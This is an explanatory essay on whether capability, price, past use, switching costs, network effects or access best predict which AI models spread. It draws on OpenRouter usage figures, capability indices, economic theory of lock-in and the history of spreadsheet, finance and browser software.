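# Switching costs, lock-in and capability as predictors of which AI models spread

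## What it means for an AI model to spread, and what might predict it

A large language model is a computer program trained on huge quantities of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Companies and research groups have released hundreds of them, but a few models account for most of the use. Predicting which model a fraudster will use, or whether a safety measure in one company's models will cover most of the public, first requires a forecast of which models people will use. The most obvious predictor is capability. Past use may be a better one, because the economics of older technologies suggests that people often stay with what they have when switching is expensive.

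In November 2026 the most capable models were not the most used, at least on one large marketplace. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, first for overall capability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). That same week, the two most used models on OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to models from many companies, both came from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). The more used of the two, V4.1 Flash 1017, had scored 32 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in October. The leader scored 58, and even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36. By the last week of November, V4.1 Flash 1017 alone accounted for about 40% of OpenRouter's traffic (刘, *DeepSeek，刷新纪录*, 2026).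 The top ten in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December included a free model from the chip maker Nvidia, but neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What there is to count

AI models reach users in two ways. A closed model runs on computers controlled by its maker or its maker's partners, and users send requests to it. The maker of an open-weight model (often called "open-source") publishes its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it. Claude and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed, while DeepSeek publishes its weights. This difference affects who sells access. In late 2025, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most closed models on OpenRouter had a single seller, while at least ten competing companies offered each of 14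 open ones.

A program uses a model through an application programming interface (API), sending a request in a fixed format and getting back the model's output. Sellers charge by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

"Spread", or proliferation, can mean several things. Most headlines report the number of users. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in early November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Google had announced a billion users for its Gemini app in August, but that figure was monthly, and 林 (2026) points out in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that opening the app once in a month is enough to count. User figures also describe products rather than models. Many people who use ChatGPT could not name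 the model that answers them, and OpenAI can change that model without reducing the user count.

Token counts measure how much text a model processes, so they give great weight to agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one job, resending their earlier work each time. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a customer whose traffic looked human. Nearly all of the agents' tokens were input, much of it text the model had already read. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of the answers generated. A model can therefore lead in tokens because a fairly small number of programs use it heavily.

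Spending corrects for some of this, since buyers think harder about a request that costs a dollar than about one that costs a tenth of a cent. But it has the opposite bias, because a free model can be widely used without generating any spending. Open-weight models can also be measured by downloads and derivatives. Downloads count how often people fetch the model's file, and derivatives count the new models that others make from it by fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples), merging it with another model or compressing it. Both measures are rough. For example, an automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while a company may download it once and use it to serve a million customers.

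These measures gave different leaders in the last days of November 2026. OpenAI had the most users. DeepSeek led in tokens on OpenRouter, where open-weight models handled 78% of the total. Yet closed models took nearly three-quarters of customer spending there, and the contest for that money was between American companies. *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 30 November Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's for the first time that year. The flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not appear in a count of downloads at all, because they cannot be downloaded.

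The best measure of a model's spread depends on the risk in question. If the concern is that a chatbot misleads people, the number of users matters. For automated hacking, tokens are a better measure, since agents do that work. Downloads and derivatives matter most when anyone who has the model's files can remove its safeguards. OpenRouter's figures are often cited because they are public and cover many companies, but they leave out the developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, models on private machines and consumer apps.

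### How capability rankings are made

One of the two common ways to rank models by capability is to give them all the same tests and average the results. *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains the current version of the index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the most heavily weighted coding test, a model changes the code of real software projects and scores zero if it gets any essential point wrong. Another test consists of 1,000 very hard exam questions. A model's score is the sum of its results, each multiplied by a fixed weight between 5% and 15%. The tests are mostly in English and mostly text.

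Scores depend on which tests are included and how they are weighted. When Artificial Analysis moved to this version in October 2026, the gap between the top model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose maker had not yet published the weights. No model led on every test, and six models came first on at least one. Scores also depend on how long a model may work on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader at the time, scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much. A customer who runs Opus 5.5 at the lowest setting therefore gets performance much closer to DeepSeek's 32 than the published ranking suggests.

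Indices from different organisations sometimes rank the leading models differently. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, while the index of the research group Epoch AI put Astra slightly ahead, at 166 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the successors to both models also held the top two places on Epoch's index in November. So the rankings are fairly reliable about which models are near the top, but less reliable about which is first. That is enough here, because the model that leads in tokens is nowhere near the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

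The other method relies on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, the public site that made it popular, a visitor types a question, two models answer without their names showing, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model then turns many thousands of such votes into one score per model. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a model A with score R_A beats a model B with score R_B with probability

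P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning a vote, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring model odds of ten to one. The software calculates the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Small leads mean very little. In a test where people grade interactive 3D scenes, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1318 points and Fable 5.2 1271. If those points follow the usual scale, graders would prefer Astra's work about 57% of the time.

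Blind votes are useful for studying spread because they show roughly what people would pick on the answers alone. Voters pay nothing, do not see the brand and have no habits to give up. The votes do not measure whether the answers are right, and voters may favour a confident tone or neat formatting.

### Staying, switching and lock-in

A switching cost is whatever a user loses in money, time, data or performance by moving from one model to another. Suppose a company has spent months adjusting its instructions to the quirks of one Claude model. A rival model may be better on every public test and still do worse with those instructions until somebody rewrites and retests them. Marketplaces like OpenRouter exist partly to make switching easier. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* explains that a developer can connect to one API and swap models without rewriting the application.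 The figures above therefore call for caution, because they come from a marketplace where switching is unusually easy, and probably from customers who wanted easy switching.

Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users with a product they would not choose if they were starting today. For example, a person with two years of saved conversations in ChatGPT is locked in if they would now prefer Gemini but stay to avoid losing that history. Someone who stays because ChatGPT still suits them best is not locked in, but the main difficulty in this subject is that the two users look the same from the outside.

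A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. Telephones are the standard example. Chatbots are a weaker one, because one person's ChatGPT account doesn't make anyone else's more useful. The effect is easier to imagine with open-weight models, where a large installed base (the people and systems already using a model) gives more companies reason to host the model and more programmers reason to write tools for it. More hosts then mean lower prices and fewer outages for its users.

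Path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on early events as well as the merits of the options. The format of OpenAI's API is a plausible example. OpenAI was early, developers wrote a lot of software around its format, and later companies found it easier to copy the format than to persuade developers to learn another. DeepSeek's API is compatible with it. Path dependence here reduces lock-in to OpenAI's models, because software written for them needs little change to run on DeepSeek's.

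Users can also avoid choosing between models by multi-homing, which means using several competing models or services at the same time. A programmer might send hard problems to Claude and bulk work to DeepSeek. Multi-homing makes a later move easier because the second supplier is already connected. It also means that one model can gain users without another losing them.

### Version, family and developer

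A forecaster also has to specify whether a forecast is about a version, a family or a developer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is a version, meaning a single release. It belongs to the Flash family, whose developer is DeepSeek. In the thirty days to 7 December 2026, OpenRouter counted 141% more tokens for V4.1 Flash 1017 than in the previous thirty days, and 37% fewer for the older V4.1 Flash. A forecast that DeepSeek would remain the top developer did well, even though a forecast that the older version would keep its traffic failed badly.

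Demirer and colleagues saw a similar pattern at Anthropic in 2025, when new Sonnet models took their traffic mainly from earlier Sonnets. Users can therefore stay loyal to a model family while switching versions often. But a family or company can also lose its popularity. In the first week of December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the leading model on OpenRouter. A year later, no xAI model was in the top ten.

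The right level for a forecast, such as version or developer, depends on how the forecast will be used. A trick that gets one version of a model to help with a crime may fail on the next, so anyone tracking the trick needs a forecast by version. Checks on who may open an account cover every model that a developer serves itself, so a forecast by developer is enough in that case. They do not cover an open-weight model run on somebody else's computers, however popular its developer is.

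### Four rival predictors

The simplest hypothesis is that the models ranked highest on capability spread the most. The DeepSeek figures count against this, but they are compatible with a weaker version, in which a model must be good enough for the job and something else decides among those that are. OpenRouter gives this kind of explanation for 2026, when open-weight models became good enough for agents and their share of tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year.

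Price is the most obvious other factor. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks cannot justify the cost of Fable 5.2. Prices differ widely even near the top of the rankings. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 to Opus 5.5's 58 and cost about an eighth as much per test task. But a low price was not enough in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores, yet open models stayed below 30% of tokens, which suggests that customers cared about something that neither price nor test scores captured.

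Predicting spread from past use means expecting the current leader to keep leading. Analysts often measure past use by retention, the share of a group of users who are still using or paying after a stated time. This forecast may well be accurate even without switching costs, because whatever made a model attractive last month is usually still there this month. The claim about switching costs is narrower because it requires state dependence, meaning that using a product raises the chance of choosing it again beyond what the user's tastes and the product's merits would explain.

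Access covers which models people can get and which they come across first. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, Android phones, the Chrome browser and its office software, so people come across it without looking for it. Law and company policy also affect access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, regardless of how well their models score on tests. Access is easy to mistake for lock-in, since an employee whose company has approved only one model will look loyal to it. Telling the four factors apart requires cases where one changes and the others stay roughly the same, such as a price cut on an unchanged model or the withdrawal of a model that people were happy with.

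## What economic theory predicts

Economists began to model switching costs and network effects in detail in the 1980s, with computers, telephones and bank accounts in mind. In some of their models, a buyer's choice depends on earlier choices by the buyer or by other people. In others, it depends on how many people the buyer expects to choose the same product. Together, the models do not determine how long an early lead lasts or whether a better product wins in the end, but usage data can help answer both questions.

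### Low prices first, high prices later

In *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) analysed two firms that sell to the same customers in two periods. Customers have no supplier at first, so they face switching costs only in the second period. Prices start low and then rise, because each firm wants to win customers who will be worth more to it later.

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey the research that followed and call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. Suppose that serving a customer costs $20 a month and that moving to another supplier costs the customer $5. In the second month the current supplier can charge just under $25, because moving to a rival that charges $20 would cost the customer $25 in total. Both suppliers foresee this in the first month, so each will give up as much as $5 to win the customer, and competition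 pushes the first price down to $15. The customer pays $40 over the two months, which is what the service cost to provide.

Price and lock-in are hard to separate as explanations for why a model spreads, because a low price attracts customers whom switching costs later keep. Falling token prices don't refute switching-cost theory, because it makes predictions about the margin over cost. A supplier can exploit its existing customers while cutting prices if its costs fall faster.

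When firms have to charge old and new customers the same price, as AI developers mostly do with their published token prices, a firm with many existing customers has more to gain from a high price and competes less eagerly for new ones. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that large market shares then tend to shrink and small ones to grow. Beggs and Klemperer, in *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs*, found something similar in a model with no final period, where some customers leave the market each period and new ones arrive. Switching costs raised prices and profits, and the high prices made the market more attractive to a newcomer even though most customers already had a supplier. So even if switching costs make customers loyal, they don't imply that the market leader will keep its share.

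### Networks and self-fulfilling expectations

Network effects are a better reason to expect a leader to stay ahead. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, wrote a buyer's gain from a product as

r + v(y) − p,

where r is what the product would be worth to this buyer if nobody else used it, v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y users, and p is the price. The extra value grows with the network, but each new user adds less than the one before. Some of it may be direct, as with telephones. It may also be indirect: a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car has more mechanics who can repair it.

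Buyers must guess how large each product's network will be before they choose. Suppose they all expect product A to have the larger network, and each values the difference at $10. A's maker can then charge up to $10 more than B's and still find buyers. If it charges a smaller premium to sell more, the expectation comes true. B could have won the same way if buyers had expected it to. Katz and Shapiro showed that several outcomes can be consistent with the same products and costs, so even a perfect capability ranking would not be enough to predict the winner.

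If the products are compatible, buyers get the benefit of one big network whichever brand they choose. Katz and Shapiro's model then has only one outcome, in which equally good firms have equal shares. Firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to want it. DeepSeek's decision to copy the format of OpenAI's API is what this theory predicts for a newcomer.

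### How chance can pick a winner

Another model, from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), leaves out pricing and foresight. It covers technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and its full set-up already appears in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Two types of adopter, in equal numbers, choose between technologies A and B. R-types naturally prefer A, and S-types B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technology with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it.

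| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. The other four terms are the natural preferences, with a_R greater than b_R and b_S greater than a_S.

Suppose that each type's natural preference is worth 11 and that every earlier adopter adds 2. At first the R-types take A and the S-types take B, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each adopter. Eventually, after 36 adopters on average, one technology gets six adopters ahead. That lead is worth 12, which is more than 11, so everyone from then on chooses the leader, even those who naturally prefer the other technology, and the lead keeps growing.

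An observer who knew all the payoffs could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. Natural preferences affect the odds. If the S-types' preference for B were worth only 3, A would need a lead of two to win them over, while B would still need a lead of six to win over the R-types, and A would win three times out of four. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives the formula for unequal numbers of the two types. With 60% R-types and both preferences back at 11, A wins about 92% of the time. Chance therefore matters most when the technologies are about equally popular on their merits.

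Arthur's result also depends on returns to adoption that keep growing. If a technology eventually stops improving as more people adopt it, the two competing technologies can both survive.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to argue that markets can settle on an inferior standard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that the metal arms that struck the paper would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competing designs soon eliminated the jamming problem, but QWERTY still became the standard in the 1890s.

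David argues that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn a layout, so manufacturers adopted the one typists knew. David called the result "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s. According to those experiments, typists retrained on the rival Dvorak layout worked so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

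Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this history in 1990. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argues that David and others also mixed up three claims, which it calls degrees of path dependence.

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A software team might toss a coin between two equally good AI models and stay with the winner for years.
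- In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice later but could not have known better. The team might pick the best model available, only for a better one to appear after moving has become too expensive.
- Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable mistake. The team knows, or could have known, that another model would leave it better off even after all the costs of moving, and a workable way to move exists, but it doesn't move.

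Only the third degree implies a market error that someone could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare, and they explain why with one of Arthur's own numerical examples. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from B, so everyone picks A, although on one reading of the numbers B would be better for everyone once it had more than thirty adopters. If people know this, they can all choose B, and if nobody knows it, nobody has made an avoidable mistake. If someone owns B, the owner can also pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on these payments, while A's owner could afford only 1,450. The payments work like Klemperer's introductory bargain, but here they help the better product overcome lock-in.

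They also reject the popular story that the VHS video format beat a superior Betamax by luck. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. When RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, the machines could record for four hours, while Betamax could record for two, and picture quality was similar. VHS was ahead within months. This shows that a head start can fail even when people want to exchange tapes. But Betamax had not built a very large installed base in two years, so the example is weaker evidence about older standards. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) found that the QWERTY keyboard layout and its French and German relatives were efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced.

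Much of this dispute matters little to a forecaster, because QWERTY remained the standard whether or not Dvorak was better, and even harmless first-degree path dependence makes past use a good predictor. The argument about ownership does affect forecasts. If it is right, a much better rival whose owner can afford to subsidise it should overtake the leader, so lock-in should protect a leader mainly against slightly better rivals.

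### One equation for choosing a model

All of these ideas fit into one equation. Suppose that each time a user chooses, every available AI model gets a score

U = q − a·p + c·L + b·N + ε.

Here q is the model's quality for the user's task and p is its price. L is 1 if the user chose this model last time and 0 otherwise, so c is the value of past use, or equivalently the cost of switching. N is the model's installed base as a share of all users, and b is the strength of the network effect. ε covers everything else that affects this user's choice on this occasion. The user picks the model with the highest score. Access enters separately, by determining which models the user can choose from.

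Under a standard assumption about how ε varies, known as logit, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_B − V_A)),

where V is the score without ε. This is the formula for Chatbot Arena votes with a different scale, and one unit of utility equals about 174 Arena points. The conversion gives a sense of how little habit it takes to outweigh a small difference in quality. A 47-point lead, like the one GPT-6.2 Astra had over Fable 5.2 in the test with 3D scenes, is worth only 0.27 units. If past use is worth 0.3, a typical Fable user is slightly more likely to stay than to move.

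The past-use term can apply to a model version, a family or a developer, and may differ among the three. Moving from one Claude Sonnet to the next may be easy while moving to Gemini is hard. The plain formula doesn't capture this difference because it treats a new model as taking users from all the others in proportion to their shares. Demirer and colleagues found that new Sonnets took users mainly from older ones, so a realistic forecast needs separate terms for the family and the developer.

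### A better rival against an old habit

Imagine two models with the same price and no network effect. Everyone uses the incumbent. A rival appears whose quality advantage is worth 1 unit, while past use is worth 2. For the incumbent's users, the incumbent scores 2 and the rival 1, so 73% of them stay. For anyone who has moved, the rival scores 3 and the incumbent 0, so only about 5% go back. The incumbent's share s therefore changes from one period to the next according to

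new s = 0.731·s + 0.047·(1 − s).

The incumbent's share falls from 100% to 73%, then 55%, then 42%, and eventually settles near 15%. Without a switching cost, it would have dropped to 27% at once and stayed there.

| Value of past use | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 55% | 42% | 15% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |

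Switching costs slow the spread of a better rival model at first, but they leave the incumbent worse off in the end because they protect whichever model a person is using now. At first that is the incumbent, but once people move to the rival, the same costs keep them there. Only 5% of the rival's users return to the incumbent each period, whereas 27% would do so without switching costs. Those who return do so because of passing preferences or the needs of a particular job.

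How much the delay matters depends on the length of a period, the time between one real decision and the next. Three periods take less than a month for a programmer who picks a model every week, but three years for a company that reviews its suppliers annually. A still better model will probably have arrived by the end of those three years, in which case the rival never benefits from its entrenched position.

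Switching costs of a fixed size slow the better model's spread, but a strong enough network effect can keep it from ever winning most users. Suppose past use has no effect, the rival is still better by 1 unit, and a network is worth 4 units when everyone belongs to it and proportionally less when fewer people do. The incumbent then keeps about 90% of users indefinitely if everyone starts on it, but gets less than 1% if everyone starts on the rival.

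Growth weakens the delay. If the number of users doubles every period and the newcomers have no habits, the incumbent's share in the first example falls to 50%, 33% and 27% over three periods, even though its existing users are as loyal as before. This matters for AI because its use has grown very fast. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. Some of that growth came from existing customers using more, so the number of people with no habits surely grew more slowly. But an existing customer starting a new project may be nearly as free to choose as a new customer. Farrell and Klemperer also expect switching costs to hinder large newcomers more when a market is not growing quickly.

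### Habit or taste?

The example assumes that past use has a known value. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from people's choices, which is hard because people also choose the same thing repeatedly when they like it. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, described this problem for events such as unemployment. Someone who has been unemployed before is more likely to be unemployed again. This may be because unemployment itself damages a person's prospects, or because some people were always more likely to lose their jobs. Heckman calls the first true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence.

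Differences in taste can look like lock-in. Suppose half of all users choose Claude 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, with no habits or switching costs. Then 82% of the people who used Claude last month will use it this month, compared with 18% of those who used something else. An analyst who ignored taste would conclude that past use had an effect of 1.5 units, when its true effect was zero.

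Longer histories help separate habit from stable taste. Suppose two people each used Claude in one of the last two months and Gemini in the other, but in opposite orders. If only stable taste matters, the order is irrelevant and both have a 50% chance of choosing Claude next. If habit explains everything, the person who used Claude most recently has an 82% chance and the other has an 18% chance. The test is imperfect because tastes change, and someone who has just moved to Claude may have taken up work that suits it.

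Temporary changes give better evidence of whether past use affects later choices than ordinary usage logs do, because they can change what people use for reasons unrelated to taste. A company might offer one model free for a month to a random half of its customers and then restore the old price. If past use matters, the customers who had the offer should keep using the model more than the rest; otherwise, the two groups should soon behave alike again. Randomly assigned defaults would work too, as would an outage that forced some customers to try another supplier.

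### What each theory rules out

Seeing a leading model stay in the lead does little to distinguish between theories, because almost all of them are consistent with it. Observations that contradict at least one theory are more useful.

If capability alone decided which models spread, well-informed people with no habits would not choose a lower-ranked model in large numbers. DeepSeek's lead on OpenRouter is evidence against that theory, but DeepSeek is also cheap, so its lead does not show whether habit played a part. A large price cut on an unchanged model that brought in no extra use would be evidence against price as an explanation.

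If lock-in is strong, existing customers will not leave quickly for a slightly better rival. In the example above, when past use is worth 5 units, only about 2% of the incumbent's users leave each period. If half of them left within a month, past use would have to be worth much less, unless the rival paid them to move or their model was withdrawn. A falling market share does not show that lock-in is weak, because existing customers may be staying while new ones choose something else. xAI's models dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten within a year, which therefore raises doubts about lock-in but does not disprove it.

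First-time users provide a separate test, because they have no current product to switch from and so switching costs give them no reason to prefer the leader. If they choose the leader much more often than its quality and price would justify, the explanation must be a network effect, its fame or easier access. Strong network effects rule out a stable and roughly equal split between similar products that do not work together. They also make it very hard for a small new product to grow without subsidies or some special group of users.

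### How well AI models fit the assumptions

Arthur assumes that adopters choose once and keep what they chose, but AI users can choose again every month, and software can switch models with every request. This alone makes permanent lock-in less likely than in the typewriter story, though switching costs may still be considerable.

Direct network effects look weak, as the case of the single ChatGPT account suggested. Indirect ones are more plausible, most obviously through shared tools. A popular model attracts programming tools, tested instructions and guides, which make it more useful to the next programmer. But when a tool works with many models, the whole industry benefits, in line with Katz and Shapiro's point about compatibility. Only tools tied to one model or one developer's models help the leader stay ahead.

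Stored data, such as saved conversations, is mostly an individual switching cost, because it doesn't benefit anyone else. But if colleagues in an organisation keep their shared files and instructions in one company's system, each new person who joins has a reason to use the same system. This is a network effect, though it may not extend beyond the organisation.

Feedback data comes closest to Arthur's idea of a technology that improves with use. More users produce more ratings and corrections, which the developer can use to train a better model. This would make early popularity self-reinforcing, but the benefit would mostly appear as higher quality, so capability rankings should reflect it. The benefit may also level off as each additional rating improves the model less, and in Arthur's model several technologies can then share the market.

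Fame may matter as much as any of these. Katz and Shapiro mention in a footnote that people can find information about popular brands more easily, may treat a large market share as a sign of quality, and sometimes follow the crowd. A person trying a chatbot for the first time may pick ChatGPT for all three reasons. The installed-base term in the equation would capture these effects too, so it would not prove that the product works better with more users.

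Open-weight models break the usual link between lock-in and rising prices. The maker of a closed model can raise its price to customers who would find it expensive to leave. Customers of a popular open-weight model can often move to another company that runs the same model and keep the instructions and tests they wrote for it. Competition between those companies should keep the price near cost, however attached customers are to the model. Klemperer's pattern of low introductory prices followed by increases should therefore be much weaker for open-weight models. Their makers also have less to gain from paying people to adopt them, unless they expect to earn the money back another way.

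## What the history of software shows

We know how contests between older software products ended. A researcher can look up which spreadsheet led the market in 1988, what reviewers thought of it, and which one led ten years later. The most useful cases are the few where somebody measured both how good the products were and how many people already used them. People retell the stories of products that held on, such as the QWERTY keyboard, and forget dominant products that faded away, so memory is a poor guide to how common lock-in is. It therefore matters how researchers chose each case.

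### What buyers paid for compatibility

The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983 and soon became the standard on IBM-compatible personal computers. Its users built up files, learned its menus and wrote macros, which are small programs that automate repetitive steps. Much of this would lose its value if they switched to a spreadsheet that worked differently.

Gandal (1994), in *Hedonic price indexes for spreadsheets and an empirical test*, estimated what compatibility with Lotus was worth. The data were the list prices and features of spreadsheets on sale between 1986 and 1991, with 91 entries in all, because a program could appear in more than one year. The method, hedonic regression, treats a product's price as the combined price of its features. In shortened form, the result was

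ln(price) = 0.66·C + 0.52·G + 0.46·L + (other features) + (year).

C is 1 for a program that can exchange files in Lotus's format, G is 1 for a program that can draw the basic types of chart, and L is 1 for Lotus's own products. Because the equation uses the logarithm of price, each feature multiplies the price by e raised to its coefficient. A compatible program therefore cost e^0.66, or about 1.93, times as much as an otherwise identical incompatible one. Charts multiplied the price by 1.68 and the Lotus name by 1.58. If list prices reflect what people would pay, they valued compatibility with Lotus more than the ability to draw charts.

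Shops often sold below list price, but Gandal found similar percentage discounts on cheap and expensive programs. Even under an extreme assumption about discounts, compatible programs cost 38% more. A bigger worry is that compatible programs tended to be better in other ways. They usually had charts and larger worksheets, for example. The regression adjusts for those features, but not for speed or ease of use, which the data did not cover.

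Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network externalities in microcomputer software*, ran a similar analysis for 1987 to 1992 and included the installed base directly. They found that a 1% larger installed base went with a 0.75% higher price, and that programs that copied Lotus's menus cost 46% more on average. *A hedonic study of network effects* reports a similar effect of network size on the price of word processors. Larger networks may not have caused the higher prices, since a program with some unmeasured merit would attract more users and also sell for more.

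Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, object that neither analysis isolates network effects. A buyer may want Lotus compatibility to open their own old files, or familiar menus to avoid relearning commands, and neither benefit depends on how many other people use Lotus. Gandal in effect replies that the market was growing so fast that few buyers had old files to protect. Both explanations give existing users a reason to stay, so who is right matters little for predicting what they will do. It matters more for predicting what newcomers will do, since they have no old files but may still want to exchange new ones.

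Not all of these price premiums protected Lotus itself. In Gandal's data, the share of spreadsheets compatible with Lotus rose from 42% in 1986 to 88% in 1989, so buyers could increasingly get the standard without buying the leader's product. Lotus's own products also had a smaller advantage outside DOS, the text-based operating system that most personal computers then ran and that users were about to leave for Windows. In a 1993 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer estimated that these products commanded an extra $272 on DOS but only $65 on other systems.

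### How well reviews predicted market share

Prices cannot show which programs won the market. The best source for that is *Major Markets*, a chapter in Liebowitz and Margolis's 1999 book *Winners, Losers, and Microsoft*. They compared market shares with magazine reviews, the closest thing buyers then had to a capability ranking, and counted a win each time a magazine named a program the best.

Lotus 1-2-3 displaced an earlier leader, VisiCalc. Reviewers thought it was much better, and by October 1983 it was outselling VisiCalc even though its list price was about twice as high. It then stayed ahead for years, while no rival was clearly better. In 1986 one reviewer thought SuperCalc 4 would take over if buyers were rational, because it did everything 1-2-3 did and more. Other critics were less impressed, and SuperCalc never came close to overtaking 1-2-3.

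Microsoft brought Excel to the PC in late 1987. PC Magazine's *A new face for spreadsheets* (1987) judged it more powerful than 1-2-3 at the same price, $495. Other reviewers mostly agreed, and 1-2-3 won only one comparison over the next decade. Excel still took about five years to overtake it, gaining roughly eight percentage points of the market a year. In 1988, 1989 and 1990, a forecaster who looked only at sales would have correctly named the next year's leader, but reviews were a better guide to who would lead in 1995.

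Liebowitz and Margolis attribute the delay to switching costs and users' patience. Software companies often overtook one another, so a Lotus customer could reasonably wait for the next version to catch up. Many gave up waiting after two disappointing versions. But Excel's technical requirements also caused some of the delay, independently of lock-in. Excel needed Windows, plenty of memory and preferably a mouse, and it was very slow on ordinary machines. In September 1988 the magazine *Personal Computing* gave it 1.3 for performance, while its rivals averaged about 7. For many users, 1-2-3 was still the better choice until hardware improved and a good version of Windows arrived in 1990.

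Borland's Quattro, the third major spreadsheet, never overtook Lotus 1-2-3, even though most critics preferred it for several years and it was cheaper at first. Between 1988 and 1995, it narrowed Lotus's lead in units sold from about seven to one to two to one. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that anyone willing to go through the trouble of switching went straight to Excel, the top-rated product. Lotus also used the courts to make Borland remove a feature that ran 1-2-3 macros.

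They also asked whether leaders' market shares "tipped". If network effects are strong, a challenger should struggle at first and then grow faster once people expect it to win. Excel's share rose fairly steadily. This is evidence against very strong network effects but compatible with ordinary switching costs, since a similar fraction of Lotus's customers might have switched each year. Market share here means share of new sales, which can change much faster than the stock of programs in use.

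The incumbent fell faster in home finance software, where Quicken replaced Managing Your Money within about three years, once reviewers considered the two roughly equal. Quicken's list price was $60, compared with $220 for Managing Your Money. Business buyers seem to have cared less about price differences, perhaps because training staff cost much more than the software. Microsoft then entered with a cheaper program, Money, and owned the operating system it ran on, but Quicken still kept 70% to 80% of the Windows market in the early 1990s.

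Web browsers are a harder case to interpret. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, but the browser gained little on Netscape Navigator until mid-1996, when reviewers began to consider it just as good. Over the next two years, market shares shifted by about forty points. The US government blamed the shift on Microsoft's bundling of Explorer with Windows and its contracts with other companies. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that quality could explain the whole shift, though they admit they cannot be certain. Both explanations may be partly right, since free distribution did little for Explorer while it was inferior but may have helped it a lot once it was good.

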